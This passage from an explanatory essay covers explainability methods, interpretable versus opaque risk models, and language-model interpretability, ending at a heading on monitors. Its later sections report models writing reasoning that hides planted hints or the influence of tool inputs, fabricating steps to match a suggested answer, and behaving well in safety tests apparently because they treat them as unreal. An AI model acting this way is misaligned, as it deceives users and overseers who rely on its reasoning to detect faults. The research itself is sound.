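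A model that uses only income shows why these properties cause trouble. If an applicant scores 80 and the reference group averages 50, completeness fixes the attribution for income at 30. Near her income, the score could rise with income in one model and fall in another. Both models can still give her 80 and the group an average of 50, as long as their scores at incomes far from hers offset the difference. An attribution of 30 therefore can't show whether a pay rise would raise her score. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

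According to the theorem, no rule based only on such attributions is guaranteed to predict how a model responds to a change better than guessing would. If the rule is meant to detect some behaviour, its guaranteed rate of true alarms is never higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms. The result holds for any class of models flexible enough to include those on which such rules fail, as neural networks are. But it is a worst-case result, and training may seldom produce such models.

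Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks too. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables, including one on credit approval, and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They tried to predict from the attributions whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Those based on LIME and simple slopes were sometimes much better on the tables, but on images the predictions from every method were close to guessing.

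This may be partly due to how they read the attributions. They took a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. But in a simple weighted sum, SHAP's attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Someone with a below-average income gets a negative number even if more income would help, as our applicant did when compared with the city customer. This would also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, since nobody is below the minimum. A careful user could correct for this problem in a simple model. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers have read attributions the same way in published applications, and by their theorem no other reading can work for every model.

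Testing the model directly is often better. The lender can run the model with 2.5 years instead of 2 to find out whether six more months would reverse the refusal. The hospital can find out whether a watermark matters by changing its pixels at random and running the model on each version. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate, a large response must extend over a range of pixel values, so enough random trials will find it. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this method works best for questions about a few features. It also requires access to the model, which an applicant usually doesn't have.

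Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend these doubts to counterfactuals and slopes in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They take all the models that training might have produced and that give the applicant her actual score, then keep only those that would also give her the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex than the first, meaning that its members are less able to fit random labels. A slope at one point fails this test if we know only that the model is smooth enough to have slopes, because the model can still do almost anything a short distance away. Counterfactuals fail for the same class of models, and SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth.

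They also show that the explanations can be repaired by adding information. SHAP becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow, and a counterfactual becomes informative if there is a known limit on how fast the output changes. For example, the lender could tell our applicant that she would score 110 with an income of 55, and that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than three points. She would then know that any income from 52 to 58 is enough. Günther and colleagues call explanations without such additions "meaningless", which is too strong because developers often have other evidence about how a model behaves. Someone who receives only the explanation does not have that evidence.

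### When the tools disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation tools in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one tool on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. Almost all accepted that the raw numbers would differ, but they wanted the tools to agree on which features mattered most, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

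Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a network that sorts news by topic, they listed the 11 most important words according to each method. In most pairs of lists, the same word appeared in the same position less than 10% of the time. For a text of average length (about 44 words), random lists would match about 2% of the time. Agreement was much higher when LIME and SHAP ranked patches of images. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But when Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of an image, ranked individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

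In another study, about two dozen practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Disagreement between LIME and SHAP does not prove that either is wrong. For our applicant, LIME gives positive weights to both features, while SHAP gives a negative number to one or the other, depending on the branch. LIME estimates the effect of a small change, and SHAP accounts for her distance from a reference. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) supports this reading with an experiment that grouped people's ages into bands. Where the grouping changed a model's output more, SHAP's attribution for age tended to change more too, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME the correlation was about 0.10, which is consistent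 with LIME measuring the slope of the output rather than its level. However, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's from run to run, which might have hidden a real effect. The experiment could not separate these two explanations.

Explanations can disagree even when only one tool is used. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP attributions for models that make the same predictions, and traces their disagreement to the type of model. A lender that switched to another type could therefore give applicants different reasons for identical decisions. In the controlled tests of *AGOP-IxG* (2026), no attribution method did best under all conditions, so there is no single best tool to adopt as a standard. Developers can also manipulate many of these tools to make a model's explanations look harmless.

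### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any learned model, can produce a picture very similar to a saliency map that looks convincing, such as one that outlines the bird in a photograph.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps even after everything the network had learned was gone. Maps from plain slopes and from a method called GradCAM changed, as they should. In maps from Integrated Gradients, many pixels switched from counting for the answer to counting against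 it, but the object's outline remained, so a person might not have noticed the difference.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Later work weakened the case for using this test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because the noise changes every time. They also pointed out that randomizing only the top layers leaves the lower layers working as before. If those lower layers never respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the top layers are randomized. Guided BackProp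 did better than plain slopes when they blurred parts of the image and checked whether the output changed most where the map was brightest. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided BackProp passed a modified test in which each picture held several objects and only one of them determined the label.

One failed test therefore does not show that a method will fail on every task, and researchers still use the test with that caution in mind. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a new method, SplitLRP, hardly changed (rank correlation of about 1.00) when the last three layers of a network were random. This result is a warning about the method but does not prove that it fails, because the lower layers were intact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can also pass the test and still be useless for the task at hand.

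The main alternative is to alter the highlighted parts of an image and see whether the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results depend on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester measures the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using artificial data, in which experimenters can change one feature alone and so know how much it contributes. But an explanation method that does well on artificial data may do badly on scans.

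### Questions the tools have helped to answer

The tools have done best when developers had a precise question, such as which features a simple model uses, and could check the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used at most ten words per text, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. When a model is a weighted sum of its features, developers can recover the weights from SHAP's attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a model's slope reliably shows whether the model responds to a small enough change in a feature.

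The tools can also expose a fault that a person would recognise on sight. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the model was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words was right on fewer of the test posts (88.6%) but more of the websites (69.0%). After seeing explanations from both models, people with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better one, even though it had the lower test score.

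In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students had studied machine learning, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow without the explanations.

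Snow is also easy to see and to recognise as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading signals in training images and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a planted signal when the model didn't depend on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reports better results for some methods.

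Newer tools may find faults that older ones miss. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. In the experiments, this revealed that models relied on small patches in the images, which conventional attribution had missed. A developer who finds such a patch can remove it from new images and see whether the model's answers change.

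## Would simpler models remove the problem?

Instead of trying to explain an opaque model, developers can use one that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they should do this for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as bail, parole and medical treatment. How widely her argument applies depends mostly on how accurate readable models are, which varies greatly with the kind of data.

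### Rudin's argument

Rudin first argues, like Rao, that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about the model in some cases, since a perfectly faithful one could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model about 90% of people, it is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody can tell from the explanation who they are.

An explanation can match most of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the American data, a rule that uses race could reproduce most of such a model's predictions even though the model itself doesn't use race.

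She adds that a judge who knows something the model ignores, such as an unusually serious charge, can't tell how far to adjust an opaque score for it. She also notes that complicated inputs make mistakes more likely. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 items of information. If people enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

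These problems might still be worth accepting if opaque models were much more accurate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age, income or number of previous offences. She points out that a graph of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, has no data behind it and no scale on either axis. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them led to significant improvements. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues won a prize with an interpretable model instead, which she reports was as accurate as the opaque ones.

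She concludes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Under her weaker proposal, organisations would only have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### A short rule list and the COMPAS score

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, compared COMPAS with a list of if-then rules. They used the records of 6,907 people who had received a COMPAS score before trial in Broward County, Florida. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

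share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by more than half a percentage point. Finding the best list is very slow in the worst case, but CORELS can discard a whole family of lists once it has proved that none of them can beat the best one so far. On these records, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list and prove that no other list of the same kind had a lower value.

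The researchers divided the records into ten parts, and ten times built a list from nine parts and tested it on the remaining one. This list is typical:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three previous offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict reoffending.
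4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

On average, the lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%. A COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 counted as a prediction of reoffending. Results varied by about two percentage points from one test to the next, so the difference is negligible. Neither is very accurate, since 46% of these people faced a new charge within two years and predicting that no one would reoffend would have been correct for the other 54%.

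This result is weaker evidence about opacity than it seems, because COMPAS is secret rather than opaque. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues also compared their rule lists with opaque learned models, which is a better test of her argument. These models included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and none was significantly more accurate than the rule lists. However, the models had only about 13 yes/no features, so they had little chance to find complicated patterns.

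### Equally good models that disagree

In three of the ten tests, CORELS produced a slightly longer list that also predicted reoffending for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three previous offences. So the prediction for a 24-year-old with two previous offences depended on which nine-tenths of the records CORELS had used. This is an example of model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate overall but decide individual cases differently. It is also called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

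Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers. Model A approves anyone with a high income, and model B approves anyone who has been in the same job for a long time.

| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long in job | 40 | 36 | Approve | Approve |
| High income, new job | 10 | 5 | Approve | Refuse |
| Low income, long in job | 10 | 5 | Refuse | Approve |
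| Low income, new job | 40 | 4 | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model makes 18 mistakes, but they give different answers for 20 people. No rule using only these two features can make fewer mistakes, so the lender can't choose between them on accuracy. Both models are also fully readable. An applicant with a high income and a new job can find out exactly why model B refused her, but that doesn't explain why the lender chose model B.

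*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures this in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to a single competing model. Both are 20% for the lender. When two models disagree about a yes/no case, one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 36% here. Less accurate models can therefore disagree on more cases.

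For data from Broward County, Marx and colleagues considered every weighted-sum model whose error rate was within one percentage point of the lowest possible. Switching models could change 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one of the other models. Across eight datasets about reoffending and missed court dates, the share of people whose prediction could change in this way ranged from 4% to 53%.

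Multiplicity is also an argument for simple models. Rudin reasons that limited data can't identify one best model, so many models may be nearly as good as the best. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. If 1,000 short rule lists were a random sample of all possible models, and one model in 10,000 were accurate enough, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the lists was. If one in 1,000 were accurate enough, the chance would be 63%. Real rule lists are not a random sample, and Rudin presents the argument as a theory, but *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves versions of it under certain assumptions.

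The conditions that make a good simple model more likely can therefore also make individual results partly arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that some patients' results depend on which of several equally valid medical models a hospital happens to use. It also cites Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, unless some other right requires a non-arbitrary one. This view is more persuasive if someone refused a loan can apply to another lender that uses a different model.

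An arbitrary score need not lead to an arbitrary decision when a person decides. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They used two similarly accurate models that disagreed about which tenth of the ranking an applicant belonged in for more than 70% of applicants, and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. But these officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and a lender that approves loans automatically has no such check.

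### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. An outside audit recommended replacing it with CatBoost, an opaque model that adds up the results of many decision trees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compared both with a readable scoring system that has whole-number weights, using data on 1,881 people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on people who reoffended and its accuracy on those who did not.

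| Model | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Readable scoring system | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 readable systems | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The readable system was only 0.7 points behind CatBoost. RisCanvi, also a fairly simple model based on a weighted sum, did much worse than either, so a simple form does not guarantee good results. RisCanvi had learned from a much smaller set of records.

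The last row shows one way to deal with multiplicity. Singh and Castillo built 78 readable systems with similar accuracy. On average, any two agreed on 91% of people, but all 78 agreed on only 70%. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the systems, because the law should resolve doubt in the prisoner's favour. This method wrongly flags far fewer people but misses more reoffenders, and accuracy measures cannot determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

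Opaque models for tables have also improved since Rudin wrote. Newer ones such as TabPFN are large networks trained in advance to take in a whole table of past cases and predict new ones without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, the family to which CatBoost belongs. Across 49 datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 and a boosted-tree model 0.828. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees on diabetes data (0.842 to 0.828) and lost to them on two sets of intensive-care records (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792).

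All these comparisons are between opaque models, so they don't directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one. But a readable model that only equals boosted trees may now be a few percentage points less accurate than the best opaque model. On 10,000 loan applications, a gap of 2 to 4 points would mean that the opaque model made 200 to 400 more correct predictions. A lender would have to test both kinds of model on its own data to find out whether such a gap exists there.

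### When a simple form is not enough

A decision tree with thousands of branches is unreadable, even though anyone can follow a single branch. Rudin accepts this and counts a model as interpretable only if its form is constrained to make it useful to people. She notes that older methods, which add one condition at a time, may use 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate. However, some problems may need 200.

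The kind of simple model also has to suit the data. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two features is present. The best weighted sum classifies only 75 cases correctly, while a decision tree that uses both features classifies all 100 correctly. A poor result from one kind of simple model therefore doesn't show that the problem needs an opaque model.

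Neural additive models are a compromise that uses a small network for each feature and adds up the results, so a developer can draw each feature's effect as a curve. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this structure makes it much easier to find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision. As with a perceptron, a computer can rank the features by influence and take as many as it needs from the top. With 20 features, finding that number takes about five checks, after some preliminary work on the small networks. But Bassan and colleagues warn against relying on the curves alone, because developers usually draw them from a sample of points, and the sample can miss a sharp dip that would reverse the decision.

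A readable rule may also predict the wrong thing. The Florida rule list treats a new criminal charge as reoffending, and many other systems use a new arrest. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. A rule can therefore predict arrests well and still be wrong about who commits crimes. A reader cannot tell this from the rule's four lines without also knowing how the police and courts produced the records.

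### Images, speech and language

Rudin's case is strongest for data in tables, because each column has a meaning of its own. A single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound means almost nothing alone, so a short rule about pixels or sound samples would be neither accurate nor informative. She acknowledges that deep neural networks have brought major gains in computer vision. No short list of rules can recognise photographs or speech nearly as well as these networks, or write text nearly as well as large language models.

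For images, she suggests changing the network instead of replacing it. She and her colleagues built networks that compare parts of a photograph, such as a sparrow's head and throat, with parts of training images and add up the similarities to identify the bird. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. The comparisons are a faithful explanation because the network uses them to identify the bird. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, and a person can't tell why two heads got a high similarity score.

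Developers can therefore often choose a readable model when they score people from a table of meaningful features, especially if the outcome is hard for any model to predict. When the input is an image, speech or free text, they can usually make only part of the system readable. For example, a hospital could use an opaque network to measure a shadow on a scan, then apply a published rule that uses the shadow's size and the patient's age to decide whether to call the patient back. Doctors could check the rule by reading it, but they would have to check the measurements by testing the network on scans.

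## Can anyone read the reasoning of a large language model?

Nobody has built a readable substitute for a large language model, so people who want to know how a model reached an answer have two options. They can study the activity inside the network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability, or they can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Both methods can partly explain some answers, but neither is reliable enough yet to show that a model has no hidden fault.

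### Why single units rarely have one meaning

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer of the network updates the list. Most units in the network respond to several unrelated things, so collecting the texts that make a unit most active and looking for what they have in common usually fails to show what the unit represents. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes these mixed responses partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them.

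Two units can represent three concepts. Suppose a network represents "Texas" by the activity (1, 0), "rabbit" by (−0.5, 0.87) and "chemistry" by (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these point 120° apart. To test for a concept, a later layer multiplies the current activity by that concept's arrow, number by number, and adds the results. If only "rabbit" is present, the test gives about 1 for "rabbit" and −0.5 for the other two, which identifies the concept. But someone who watches only the first unit will see it change for all three concepts. The test also fails if all three are present together, because the arrows add up to zero, so this code works only when few concepts are active at once.

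A sparse autoencoder takes advantage of that condition. It is a second network, which converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Researchers train it to minimise

rebuilding error + λ × amount of activity in the long list

where a larger λ leaves fewer numbers active. They call each entry in the long list a feature. This is an internal feature, a pattern in the network's activity, and not an item of input such as income.

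Researchers then label each internal feature by reading the texts that activate it, but the labels are often too coarse. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each one that looked like a "say 'during'" feature was active in only some of the contexts.

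### From features to a circuit

A list of active concepts does not show how they produce an answer. To find the connections between concepts, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the network's units instead of rebuilding their activity. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Substituting these features for the original units gives a replacement model that is easier to inspect.

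The replacement is far from exact. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make up the difference. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one token to another. The influence of one internal feature on another is then

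influence = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

and the influences on a feature add up to its total input, much as the parts of a simple loan score add up to the total. The resulting graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program keeps only the most influential parts. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.

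Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state where Dallas is, and traced how the model arrived at "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first have identified the state and then its capital. The graph contained both routes, a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a longer one through "Texas".

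Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers had to test it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate "Texas" step, but it doesn't show that the graph includes everything the model uses.

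The same method showed the model planning rhymes in poetry. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

### What the traces miss

The researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

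Some of the gaps come from holding attention fixed. The model correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model had picked 1945 over the other dates, which is what most people would want to know. In another case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were correction terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the model gives an answer because something has suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

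Better software may fill some of these gaps. But many kinds of circuit search have been proven intractable in the worst case, which suggests that no method will fill them for every network.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe. For example, if a model had a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and an inspection detected such mechanisms 25% of the time with no false alarms, finding nothing would lower the chance of danger only to about 8%. With a 95% detection rate, the chance would fall to about half a percent. Nobody knows the true detection rate for faults that matter.

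### Simpler methods often do as well

If internal features correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differed from those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations, fitted to labelled examples, and takes far fewer resources to make. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

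Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on other tasks, including finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly seeing promising results whose advantage disappeared once they found a strong, simple method to compare against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known true features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

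The choice of task may partly explain the disappointing results. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues accept that probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but they expect that coming up with the right one will often be harder, and they designed their method to help with that. The 9% result is harder to discount, because a method that misses most of the true features may also fail to suggest the right hypothesis.

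### Words that a model is ready to say

A newer method avoids the need to label features by hand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Leaving out a scaling step, it calculates

word scores = W × J × h

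where h is the activity at some layer, and W is the model's own table for turning its final activity into a score for each word. J estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final activity at the current token and later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 texts, so that the scores would reflect what the activity generally leads the model to say and not just its role in one sentence.

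The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

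The patterns that the lens can read account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, but they have a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the internal pattern for each concept into a part the lens can express, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. They then swapped one concept for another using only one part at a time, with equal strength for both. The new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the readable part, and in 5% when they swapped the rest.

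The lens has also revealed signs of misconduct, showing words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests of other models, it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those patterns could bring out previously absent malicious behaviour. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend on the model representing the situation as unreal.

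But the lens can miss information that a model is using. In one experiment the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens unless the researchers asked the model which part of speech came next. A model could use sensitive information in the same automatic way without the lens showing it. The lens is also limited mainly to concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *J-Space*, an explainer from outside Anthropic, reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's research on its own models.

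### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they give a final answer. People can read it without special tools. The model can also use these steps to work out its answer, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. But the text doesn't necessarily include everything that affected the answer.

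Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch by tracing the circuit behind one such text. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by five. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

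Circuit tracing is too slow and unreliable to check thousands of answers like this, so researchers usually plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. For example, the hint may state that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The result is

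faithfulness rate = switches that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Chen and colleagues used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), testing six kinds of hint on questions from two standard sets, MMLU and GPQA. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time in this study, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

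Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more likely to acknowledge the hint.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgements, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. A second judging procedure, which searched for key phrases before consulting a panel of language models, put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. We can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless we also know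 which hints were used and how the responses were judged.

The kind of hint also made a large difference. Models acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time, and one that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, though a short final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, users who see only the answer will seldom learn about the hint.

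### When the influence comes from an email or a tool

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside artificial tests with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically opposite questions and support it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also answer yes when asked whether it is shorter. The study found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not completely faithful.

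Language models increasingly act as agents that read emails, search files and use other software, so information outside the user's request may influence them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions along with evidence of the user's preferences, such as political views. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a software tool. It was either a direct summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

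They used a stricter test than a mere mention of the evidence. The chain of thought had to record a decision to adapt the answer to the user. The share of answers that follow the preference without recording that decision is

silent adoption = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and a fifth of those record the decision, 40% of all answers follow it without recording the decision. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this difference.

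Some answers may have matched a preference by coincidence, since each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence. Coincidence also would not easily explain why the model reasoned less openly when the same words came through a tool.

### Can a monitor still catch misconduct?

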